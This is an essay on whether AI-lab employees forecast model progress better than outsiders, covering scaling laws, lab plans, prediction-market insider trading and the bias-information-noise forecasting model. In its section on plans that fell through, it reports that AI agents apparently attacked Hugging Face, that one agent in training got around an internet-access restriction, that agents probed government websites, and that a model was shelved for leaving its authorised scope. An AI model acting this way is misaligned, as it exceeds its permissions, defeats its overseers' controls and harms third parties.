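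An employee who has watched a lab's longest runs knows whether the performance of that lab's method levels off and roughly when. An outsider with access only to short runs may have no way to tell. This may be the clearest case in which scaling results give insiders an advantage that expertise can't replace.

Labs have published some of the general pattern of their scaling results. Meta reported that Muse Spark's success rate on its training problems rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, and that the model also improved smoothly on problems it had not trained on. The announcement included graphs, but its text gave no fitted constants. Outsiders can't just take constants from academic papers, because Khatri and colleagues found that different training methods have different performance ceilings.

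### From loss to useful ability

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, of which 1.70 is irreducible. Given the exponents in the table, a thousand times the compute would reduce its loss to between 1.90 and 1.93. Such a forecast is useful to few people until someone can say what a 0.03 difference in loss means for programming or research.

Forecasters usually predict benchmark accuracy from compute in two steps. They first use compute to predict a measure such as loss, or the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and then use that measure to predict accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a paper with an Apple intern among its authors, proposes skipping the intermediate step. It finds that a simple power law relates compute to the logarithm of benchmark accuracy, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters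 stays fixed.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are much less optimistic. They reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Their results could be consistent with the more optimistic findings, since a fixed training recipe is easier to predict than a varied collection of experiments. If so, a lab could predict benchmark scores fairly well while it kept its recipe stable, but less well whenever it changed the recipe.

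Models with the same loss can differ in ability for several reasons. Average loss weights every token equally, although some tokens matter much more for a given task, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts task accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the model's past scores. Training data also matters. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same compute on different data can perform differently on the same tasks.

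The scoring rule also affects how quickly results appear to improve with scale. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted success rates to compute and found that the exponent rose from 0.121 to 0.375 as the number of attempts allowed per problem increased. An insider who says that a lab's results are improving quickly with scale could be describing either end of that range, so the claim is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the model was allowed.

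Labs have more data than outsiders on how loss relates to test scores, because they can compare the two across many unreleased models. But they don't seem to have a reliable theory of the relationship. In a discussion of GPT-4.5 quoted on the notes page *GPT 4.5*, a speaker, apparently from OpenAI, said that test loss is predictable but that lower loss turns into greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In some of the runs by Khatri and colleagues that used small batches of problems, the model kept improving on held-out problems like those in its training set but stopped improving on outside benchmarks, so an employee who saw only the held-out results would have been too optimistic.

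### Experiments that failed

Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, so outsiders see many promising methods and seldom learn which ones a lab has already tried and dropped. Small-scale results are a poor guide to which methods will fail at larger scale. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that looked better with little compute could turn out worse with a lot, and that some choices made training unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. Few academics can afford the larger runs needed to find this out.

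Forecasting skill would barely help an outsider who knew that one of six published methods works at full scale, but not which one. The outsider could do no better than give each method a 17% chance, for an average Brier score of 0.14. An employee who had seen the six experiments could score close to zero.

Buck Shlegeris thinks, for example, that OpenAI's staff learned long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself produce massive gains in capability. At least one outside scenario of rapid AI progress depended partly on such gains, so the negative result would have been useful to people forecasting several years ahead. He gives no dates or internal data, and because "massive" is vague, it is unclear how negative the result was.

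Failed experiments can also mislead the people who ran them. Khatri and colleagues did the final layer's calculations with greater numerical precision, which raised the estimated ceiling of one training method from 52% to 61% of problems solved. A lab that had tested the method without this change might have dropped it, and its employees would then have been confidently wrong about what the method could do.

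### How long the secrets last

The most important scaling result known to have been kept secret concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reports that a 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, implied that the best number of parameters grows as *C*^0.73, where *C* is compute. In 2022, the Chinchilla study from Google's DeepMind lab put the exponent at 0.50. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would have about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data under the older law, but 10 times as much of each under the newer one. Outsiders who trusted the older law would have expected models to grow much larger than they should.

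Shlegeris says, without offering evidence, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. A remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at an online meetup in 2021 fits this claim. *GPT-4 Predictions* recounts that Altman said GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. About 250 people attended, and Altman had a written summary removed afterwards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI could have had other reasons to avoid a bigger model, such as running costs. If the remark did reflect the Chinchilla result, OpenAI knew it at least a few months before the public.

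The remark also let outsiders try to work out what employees with access to the relevant experiments already knew. In the discussion *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, one commenter understood the plan to be a variant of GPT-3 trained for much longer. Another asked whether Altman had said this or whether it was an inference, since it didn't match their memory or the notes they had read.

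The Chinchilla episode also suggests that private scaling curves can be wrong, since the law it overturned came from a lab. Pearce and Song trace much of the error to the way the 2020 study counted parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) used more than 900 training runs to investigate it. Smaller errors persist, and *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* finds that one of the standard Chinchilla fitting methods is biased even on perfect data. Applying that method to published data for Meta's Llama 3 would lead to a model that is too small and waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

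OpenAI's early work on reasoning models stayed secret for longer. Reinforcement learning trains these models to write out a chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came out four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. The project had already existed inside OpenAI for about ten months by the time of the preview, so a capable open version came about 14 months after the project's first known date. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method, so staff may not always realise that they have private information.

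The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how long a lab's lead lasts after release. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, up from its earlier estimate of three. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that on another index, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The lag varies with the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a visual test based on furniture assembly.

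If open developers reach the same ability independently, the methods it requires can't have stayed secret for much longer than the time the model spent inside the lab before release plus the lag between its release and the open developers' match. For o1, the time inside the lab was more than twice as long as the lag.

Open developers may not have matched closed models' performance independently. If they relied on distillation, as Shlegeris suspects, their lag behind closed models understates the gap in methods, because they could match a closed model's answers without knowing how the lab trained it to produce them.

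Epoch AI's data show how hard it is to settle this from outside the labs. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index in January 2026, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have had excellent methods of its own or may have saved compute by learning from stronger models, and the scores fit either explanation.

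Distillation also copies only a model's capabilities. Outsiders can't learn from a model's answers which scaling exponent its developer fitted or which methods failed along the way, so an open developer can catch up in four months and still forecast the lab's next model less accurately than the lab's own staff. Outsiders learn these facts when a lab publishes them, when employees talk, or when someone else pays to repeat the experiments.

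## Knowledge of company plans

An employee can use scaling results to estimate how good a lab's next model should be. To forecast when the public will get it, the employee also needs to know the company's plans, meaning its release dates, training schedules, compute purchases, research priorities and prices.

Plans differ from test scores and scaling curves because the company can decide to carry them out. If managers decide on Monday to launch a model on Thursday, a receptionist who has seen the launch invitations could forecast the launch as well as the chief scientist. Anyone who hears of the decision can give the launch a 95% chance without understanding how the model works.

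The company controls some of its plans more than others. It can change its prices overnight. It chooses its release dates, though bad test results may force it to postpone. Its compute purchases depend on suppliers delivering on time, and its training schedule depends on that hardware working. Its research priorities determine only what staff will attempt, so knowing them helps much less in forecasting what staff will achieve.

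Many employees usually know about a launch beforehand. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) sorts bets on politics by who decides the outcome, and rates the risk of insider knowledge highest where an institution decides. Even when one person makes the final decision, others advise on it and carry it out. A model launch is probably similar, since engineers have to prepare servers and press officers have to write the announcement.

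Some of these people can also change a launch date, so a manager could make a wrong forecast right by moving a launch by two days. Two law professors, Macey and Enriques (2026), examine this problem for betting markets in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*. According to Edelstein (2026), in *Guidance For Use Of Prediction Markets*, they would let lawfully informed people trade but ban contracts that are open to manipulation.

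### Plans that fell through

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Employees who had heard only about the October plan would have been confidently wrong. Nobody at the company could have known before the tests that the release would be shelved. The staff who ran the tests were probably the first to have reason to doubt the date, and the managers who made the decision knew before the press reported it on 28 September.

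Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and then announced a more advanced model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, according to *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (United Daily News, 2026). The product team presumably learned first that 3.5 Pro had been shelved, while employees in other departments may have still expected it. An employee who knew only that Google was preparing a new top model could have been right on a question about "Google's next flagship" but wrong on one that named Gemini 3.5 Pro.

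Training schedules also changed at short notice. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out an attack earlier that month on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It announced the pause on 18 August. Someone who saw the training schedule in June could not have foreseen this, because the attack had not happened yet. From 20 July, about four weeks before the announcement, managers and investigators had reason to expect a disruption.

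The next pause gave insiders less warning. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September the company had said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If that incident was the cause, the staff who dealt with it had at most five days' warning before the announcement. The Associated Press, however, linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

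Insiders need some skill to use a plan well, because they have to judge how likely it is to fail. Suppose that 80% of the launches a lab schedules for the coming month take place on time. An employee who trusts the schedule fully and forecasts 98% every time will average a Brier score of about 0.19. A colleague who allows for failures and forecasts 80% will average 0.16. An outsider who has no idea and forecasts 50% will get 0.25, so even the naive employee keeps most of the insider's advantage.

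Outsiders can't easily tell how often plans fail, because they mostly hear about cancellations that a lab announces or someone leaks. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A long-serving employee has seen many more abandoned plans than outsiders hear about, and that knowledge stays useful after any launch date has passed.

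### Misjudged demand

A company can carry out its plan and still misjudge how customers will respond. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage grew about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter of 2026 (Clubic, *'It surprised us'*, 2026).

The error was smaller than those figures suggest, because they are annualized rates. Demand growing 80 times a year roughly triples in a quarter (the fourth root of 80 is 2.99), while demand growing 10 times a year multiplies by about 1.8. By the end of March, demand was therefore about 1.7 times what the plan implied. That is still a large error over three months for managers who could see every sale.

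Better access to Anthropic's records might not have helped much, since many of the customers had probably not yet decided to buy. The plan may also not have been the company's best guess, because unused computing capacity is expensive and a cautious company may plan for less growth than it expects. Amodei's surprise suggests that caution was not the whole explanation.

A mistake about demand can also disrupt other plans. A lab that runs short of compute may have to raise prices, limit usage or take machines away from training. Even if an Anthropic employee had memorised the company's plans in January, those plans were based on conditions that no longer held by April.

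### Betting on model releases

Polymarket and Kalshi, the best-known public prediction markets, let people bet on when labs will release models. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 10 cents implies a probability of about 10%. One set of Polymarket contracts, on the release date of Google's Gemini 3.0, attracted 3,568 traders and about $6 million in bets, according to Struct, a website that tracks these markets.

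The contracts specified what counted as a release. Google had to announce that the model was available to the general public. An open beta or a rolling waitlist that anyone could join was enough, but a closed beta was not. Under rules like these, an employee who knew a model's launch date could still lose a bet by not knowing that the lab would release it only to selected partners, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

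Knowing the date is worth most when the question covers a short period. Suppose outsiders know only that a lab releases a new model every 60 days on average, at random times. The chance of at least one release in the next *t* days is then

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/60}$$

This gives a 15% chance of a launch in the next ten days and more than 99% in the next year. An employee who knows that a launch is coming next Tuesday has a large advantage on the ten-day question and almost none on the one-year question.

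Market prices show a similar pattern. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective compared 56 Polymarket contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen. Contracts that named an exact day cost 10 cents on average, while those covering more than a week cost 43 cents. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would make a profit of $9,000 on an exact-day contract and $1,325 on a longer one.

Most documented cases of suspected insider trading on Polymarket involve contracts of this kind, on whether something will happen by a certain date. In *ForesightFlow*, Nechepurenko (2026) lists eight documented cases across military, regulatory and corporate subjects. The companion paper, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), reports that seven of the eight (87.5%) involve a deadline.

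### Suspected insiders at OpenAI and Google

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told employees in early 2026 that the company had fired a worker over such bets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the worker or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell how accurate that person's forecasts were.

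WIRED also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts. The positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, according to Gizmodo. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes another case, in which 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI presented its web browser. New accounts that all bet the same way just before an announcement are suspicious, but their owners could have been acting on a leak or copying one another.

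In one of the bets, placed after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, a new account bet that he would return and made over $16,000. The account's owner may have known about the negotiations, or may have guessed well from the heavy press coverage.

The case against the Google engineer is better documented. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he risked about $2.75 million through one Polymarket account and that the internal tool he used had a banner reading "Google Confidential" in red.

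The same account may also have bet on when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. Dubach's blog post *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, written before the charges, says the account had already made more than $150,000 from those bets. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention Gemini, so it is unclear whether the bets were based on private information.

In the best-known Kalshi case, which is unrelated to AI, YouTube star MrBeast's company fired a video editor after Kalshi found that the editor had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success, according to Pollard (2026, *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*).

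### Studies of informed trading

Academic studies have looked for similar patterns across whole markets. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of an account with a market on five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
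- how profitable it was
- how close it came to the event
- how consistently the trader bet in one direction

The screen scored accounts separately for each market because an insider may know about one event and nothing about the next. It flagged 210,718 pairings of an account and a market. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, far more often than expected by chance, and made an estimated $143 million in anomalous profit. That is about $680 per pairing, so the typical suspicious bet was much smaller than the ones that made the news.

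The 69.9% win rate is hard to interpret because profitability is one of the screen's five signals, so the screen favors winning bets. Mitts and Ofir compared the result with randomly shuffled data, but the figure still isn't a reliable measure of how often insiders are right. They acknowledge that they can't see what any trader knew, and that some of the patterns may be coincidence.

The study also counts some forecasting skill as informed trading. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts mentions people who built county-by-county models of the 2024 US presidential election. He classes their results as non-public information because nobody else had them. For judging lab insiders, these people count as skilled forecasters, because they had no special access and drew better conclusions from public facts. A screen based on bets and profits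 can't distinguish them from someone who had seen a secret document.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues, at London Business School and Yale, came closer to separating private information from forecasting skill. They studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts using a sign-randomisation test, which compares an account's real results with what it would have earned if the direction of its bets had been random. About 3% of accounts, some 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that the study identified 1,950 accounts as possible insiders. Stephanie reports in *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds* that these suspected insiders moved prices faster than other accounts did, but that their trades were tied to isolated events.

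That is roughly what one would expect from someone with inside information but no unusual skill. A skilled forecaster should do well on many unrelated questions, while someone who has seen a launch schedule should do well on the launches it lists. The evidence is limited, though, because researchers have little chance of detecting an owner's skill from an account that bets on only a few events.

Outsiders may struggle to learn a lab's plans by watching for suspicious bets. Nechepurenko proposes a score that measures how much of a price movement happened before the news came out. If a contract opened at 20 cents, stood at 60 cents just before the announcement and paid out at $1, half of the movement came early. In a trial on 725 markets, the score did not separate them from a comparison group when the time of the news was approximate. Prices can also rise early because traders have read public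 clues correctly.

### The rules on trading

The rules on such trades became stricter in 2026. In February the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the United States, confirmed that its anti-fraud rule covers such trades. It also announced its first fines, against the MrBeast editor and a political candidate. In April it brought a case against a soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the fate of Venezuela's president. More companies have also extended their bans on insider stock trading to prediction markets, according to The Information.

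The rules still have gaps. Mitts and Ofir note that the commission's rule allows people to trade on lawfully obtained commercial information if they commit no deception or fraud, and they want regulators to spell out that the rule covers employees who break a duty of confidentiality. A bill in Congress would ban such trading by federal officials and congressional staff, but not by AI lab employees. Stricter rules would also hurt outside forecasters, because prices would reflect less of what insiders know.

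### What a winning bet says about skill

The trading cases are good evidence that access to company plans helps traders make money on questions that settle soon and have clear rules. They provide almost no evidence about skill on long-range questions, since a trader who had seen one launch calendar could win five bets on release dates.

The published cases probably also make inside information look more reliable than it is. Journalists and investigators notice accounts that win large sums, and Mitts and Ofir's screen gives extra weight to profit. An OpenAI employee who bet in early September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Astra would be out by the end of October would have used real private information, lost the money and attracted little attention.

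## How to separate access from skill

A betting record can show that someone won, but not why. To find out why, a researcher needs forecasts of many events from groups of people and a way to divide their errors by cause, such as the BIN (bias, information and noise) model. Satopää and colleagues built the model to learn how training and teamwork improve forecasters, so applying it to lab insiders takes some care.

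### Two coins

Their opening example is a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25% every time. Someone who learns the result of the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These forecasts vary a lot, but usefully, because the variation tracks the outcome. Their variance is 0.0625, and so is their covariance with the outcome (a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together). The two figures always match for a perfectly rational forecaster.

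Suppose the forecaster learns the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The forecasts are then 0% or 60%. They are biased because they average 30%, when the right average is 25%.

Noise arises when a forecaster mistakes an irrelevant fact for a relevant one. Suppose a forecaster hears the results of two tosses and thinks both count, although one belongs to a different game. The forecaster says 100% after hearing of two heads and 0% otherwise. The average forecast is still 25%, so there is no bias. But the variance of the forecasts is now 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is related to the outcome and 0.125 is noise.

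The forecaster who knows nothing has an average Brier score of 0.1875, and the one who knows the first toss averages 0.125. The noisy forecaster knows as much about the real game as the one who knows the first toss, but averages 0.25, worse than the forecaster who knows nothing. A lab employee could end up in the same position by giving a lunchtime rumour as much weight as a test result.

### From coins to real events

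Real events don't come with a list of relevant facts. The model therefore adds up all the signals that bear on an event, including ones that nobody can see yet, into a single number, *Z*\*. The event happens if *Z*\* is above zero. A forecaster has seen only some of the signals, has perhaps mixed in some irrelevant ones, and arrives at a different number, *Z*. Satopää and colleagues assume that both numbers follow normal distributions and scale *Z*\* so that its variance is 1. They then define three quantities:

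- Bias, *μ*, is the average of *Z* minus the average of *Z*\*. A positive value means that the forecaster overestimates how often events of this kind happen.
- Information, *γ*, is the covariance of *Z* with *Z*\*. It runs from 0 (the forecaster knows nothing useful) to 1 (the forecaster knows everything).
- Noise, *δ*, is whatever variance of *Z* remains after subtracting that covariance. It starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

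The forecaster then states the probability

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

This formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would allow for both, and the corrected forecasts would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free person with less information. Nobody could then estimate the three quantities separately. (An outsider who knows how noisy an insider is can make a similar correction on the insider's behalf.)

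The model also describes groups, treating their members as interchangeable and events as independent, and it needs forecasts on many questions. It can't show whether a single wrong forecast came from bias or noise. Satopää and colleagues give the example of Nate Silver's 70% forecast that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016, which could have been off for either reason or could have been sound. The same is true of a single prediction by a lab's chief executive.

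### Dividing up the credit

To estimate how much each cause contributes to a gap in forecasting scores between two groups, analysts can change one quantity at a time and measure how much the score changes. The amount attributed to each cause depends on the order in which they change the quantities.

A group with no information and unlimited noise would say 0% or 100% at random, so on events with a base rate of 50% it would score 0.5 on average. A group with full information and no noise would score 0. If the first group loses its noise before gaining information, its members say 50% every time and score 0.25. Gaining full information then takes them to 0, so each change appears to be worth 0.25. If they gain the information first, their score stays at 0.5 because the noise still makes their forecasts random. Removing the noise then appears to be worth the whole 0.5.

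Satopää and colleagues deal with this by averaging each component's contribution over every possible order. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In this example, information gets (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125 and noise gets (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375. With bias included, there are six orders to average.

Shapley values add up to the whole gap, which the shares from the briefing test and the removal test need not do. But the averaging used to calculate them is only an accounting convention. A government deciding whether to demand a lab's documents wants to know how much those documents would help its current forecasters, and the briefing test measures this directly.

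### What the tournament data show

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, the volunteer programme that produced the superforecasters. They used yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011, and coded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The main results use forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, and the pattern differs somewhat for earlier or later forecasts.

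The table compares untrained individuals with superforecasters on the same 140 questions. The last column gives the Shapley values.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (*μ*) | 0.36 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Information (*γ*) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Noise (*δ*) | 1.02 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 | |

Superforecasters drew nearly twice as much information from the world as untrained volunteers, but this explains only about a sixth of their advantage, while half came from lower noise. Training in probability, which the project's designers intended to reduce bias, also worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

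Satopää and colleagues also estimated how much each component would contribute to bringing the weaker group in each comparison to perfect accuracy. Removing noise would provide about half of the improvement, removing bias about a quarter, and adding the missing information about a quarter. Across the six comparisons, the share from bias ranged from 16.5% to 34.5%, and the share from information from 15.3% to 26.7%.

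The volunteers all worked from public information, and IARPA picked questions on which specialised knowledge would help as little as possible, so their results don't show that a lab insider's secrets are worth about a quarter of what matters in forecasting. The equivalent of a lab insider on the Serbian question would have been a diplomat who had sat in the negotiations, and the tournament had no group of such people. The shares also depend on how noisy forecasters are to begin with. Most of the volunteers were noisy, so they had a lot to gain from reducing that noise.

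### An insider and an outsider

An invented example shows how this could work for a lab. In it, half of the events happen and neither forecaster is biased. The insider (*γ* = 0.5, *δ* = 1) has more information but is noisier than the outsider (*γ* = 0.3, *δ* = 0.1).

Under these assumptions the expected Brier score has a fairly simple formula. Write *Y* for the outcome (1 or 0). Since *Y*² equals *Y*, the expected score is

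$$E[(Y-p)^2] = E[Y] - 2E[Yp] + E[p^2]$$

and *E*[*Y*] is ½. For the other two terms, let *ε* be a standard normal variable unrelated to everything else. The stated probability *p* is the chance that *W* = *Z* − √(1−*γ*) *ε* is positive, and *W* has variance (*γ* + *δ*) + (1 − *γ*) = 1 + *δ*.

*E*[*Yp*] is therefore the chance that *Z*\* and *W* are both positive, and their correlation is *γ*/√(1+*δ*). *E*[*p*²] is the chance that two versions of *W*, with the same *Z* but separate draws of *ε*, are both positive. Their correlation is (*γ*+*δ*)/(1+*δ*). Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation *ρ* are both positive with probability ¼ + arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π). Putting these together gives

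$$B(\gamma,\delta) = \frac14 - \frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1+\delta}} + \frac1{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{\gamma+\delta}{1+\delta}$$

As a check, a forecaster with no information and no noise scores 0.25, and one with full information and no noise scores 0.

| | Outsider's information (*γ* = 0.3) | Insider's information (*γ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's noise (*δ* = 0.1) | 0.217 | 0.184 |
| Insider's noise (*δ* = 1) | 0.295 | 0.270 |

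The outsider scores 0.217 and the insider 0.270, so the outsider wins by 0.053 despite knowing less. Both counterfactual tests still show that access helps. A briefing would improve the outsider's score by 0.033, to 0.184, and losing access would worsen the insider's by 0.025, to 0.295. Averaged over the two orders in which access and noise can be changed, access improves a score by 0.029 and the outsider's lower noise improves it by 0.082. The difference between these two effects is the outsider's 0.053 lead.

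The insider even does worse than someone who answers 50% to every question, because the insider mistakes irrelevant signals for real ones and states probabilities that are too extreme.

These inputs are made up, and they favor the outsider. The insider is about as noisy as an untrained volunteer in the tournament, while the outsider is much less noisy than the superforecasters were. If the insider's *δ* falls from 1 to 0.3, roughly the superforecasters' level, the insider's score improves to 0.211 and beats the outsider's. The two scores are equal when the insider's *δ* is about 0.35.

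Giving the insider more information would not have the same effect. With *δ* fixed at 1, no value of *γ* brings the score below about 0.23. An insider with full information (*γ* = 1) and this much noise would always forecast 0% or 100%, be wrong a quarter of the time, and score 0.25.

That last case is an implausible description of a person. An employee who has seen a signed launch order is unlikely to be distracted by rumours about the launch date. Decisive private information probably reduces noise as well as adding information, so an analyst who attributes all noise reduction to skill would underestimate the effect of access. The example may therefore be badly misleading for questions that one document can settle. It fits better where insiders have several partial clues, such as a promising small experiment, an optimistic manager and a disappointing test.

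The same formula shows why the tournament's shares don't apply to every forecaster. If the disciplined outsider improved from 0.217 to a perfect score, 74% of the improvement would come from more information and 26% from less noise. For the noisy insider, about 65% would come from less noise.

### Where expertise comes in

The example assumed that the insider's extra information came entirely from access. Nobody could assume this with real data, because *γ* measures the useful information in someone's forecasts, whatever its source.

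Expertise lets a person get more information from the same facts. An engineer may know that a flat stretch in a training curve often ends once the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) comes down. A lawyer at the same company may look at the same curve and see only a model that has stopped improving. They have the same access, but the engineer's forecasts will follow the outcome more closely and so have a higher *γ*.

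*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on the theory behind the model, states explicitly that forecasters' information differs both in what is available to them and in how they decide to use it. In the experiment behind one of its data sets, 416 undergraduates guessed people's weights from photographs. Everyone saw the same pictures but could pay attention to different parts of them. Because the researcher sees only the forecast, they can't distinguish information a forecaster ignored from information the forecaster never had.

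In the tournament, superforecasters had a *γ* of 0.60, compared with 0.32 for untrained individuals. The superforecasters worked in teams and could share what they found, but all of it was public. If a researcher found the same gap between OpenAI employees and outsiders, many readers would attribute it to inside information.

The problem also affects language models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast news events. Every copy got the same questions and evidence, and only the scoring rule used to reward them differed. On 965 new questions, copies with similar overall accuracy still differed in the estimated contributions of bias, information and noise, so measured information can apparently change even when access stays the same. Most of the copies came from a single training run each,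 so some of the differences may be chance.

How much this matters for labs depends on how much expertise improves forecasts, and evidence from other fields suggests that it sometimes helps little. *Forecasting Social Science* examines 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects and finds academics only slightly more accurate than non-academics. But technical knowledge may help more in forecasting an AI lab's next model than in guessing the result of a survey experiment.

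Suppose that half of the insider's extra information in the example came from expertise. Without access, the insider's *γ* would then fall from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of to 0.3, and the score would worsen from 0.270 to 0.282. Access would therefore improve the insider's score by 0.012, about half of the earlier figure. But the insider's and the outsider's actual scores would be the same under either assumption, so no analysis of those scores alone could distinguish the two cases.

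Separating access from skill requires either changing the same person's access or changing access at random in one of two similar groups. Satopää and colleagues tried the second approach in a small pilot in which people predicted the moves of computer programs in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. One group saw about twice as many earlier rounds as the control group. Another saw the same rounds as the control group but with random errors, and a third saw errors that all went in one direction. Their model's estimates matched what the researchers had done to each group. Because the researchers had controlled who saw what, they could attribute the extra information to access.

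### Forecasting a laboratory trial

The closest thing to a briefing test on an AI question comes from a trial of whether AI helps beginners with biology. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would finish all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

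| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of the forecasters had seen the results, so this round compares expertise with general forecasting skill when access is equal. The virologists knew the most about the work and did worst. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and a single trial is a poor basis for ranking forecasters. Only nine trial participants finished all three tasks, and as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out, one or two lucky participants could have swung the outcome.

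The people who ran the trial were in no better position to predict its results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that they assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they calculated how many participants they needed. Those rates were further from the actual results than the outside forecasters' medians. A planning assumption isn't quite a forecast, because researchers may choose it partly to suit the size of study they can afford. But this team had consulted experts and run pilot tests, and still found the tasks much harder for beginners than expected.

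Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. The briefing test is trivial for questions about the trial itself, because anyone who has read the result can repeat it, and the large gap between superforecasters and virologists disappears. The test is interesting for questions that the result informs but does not settle.

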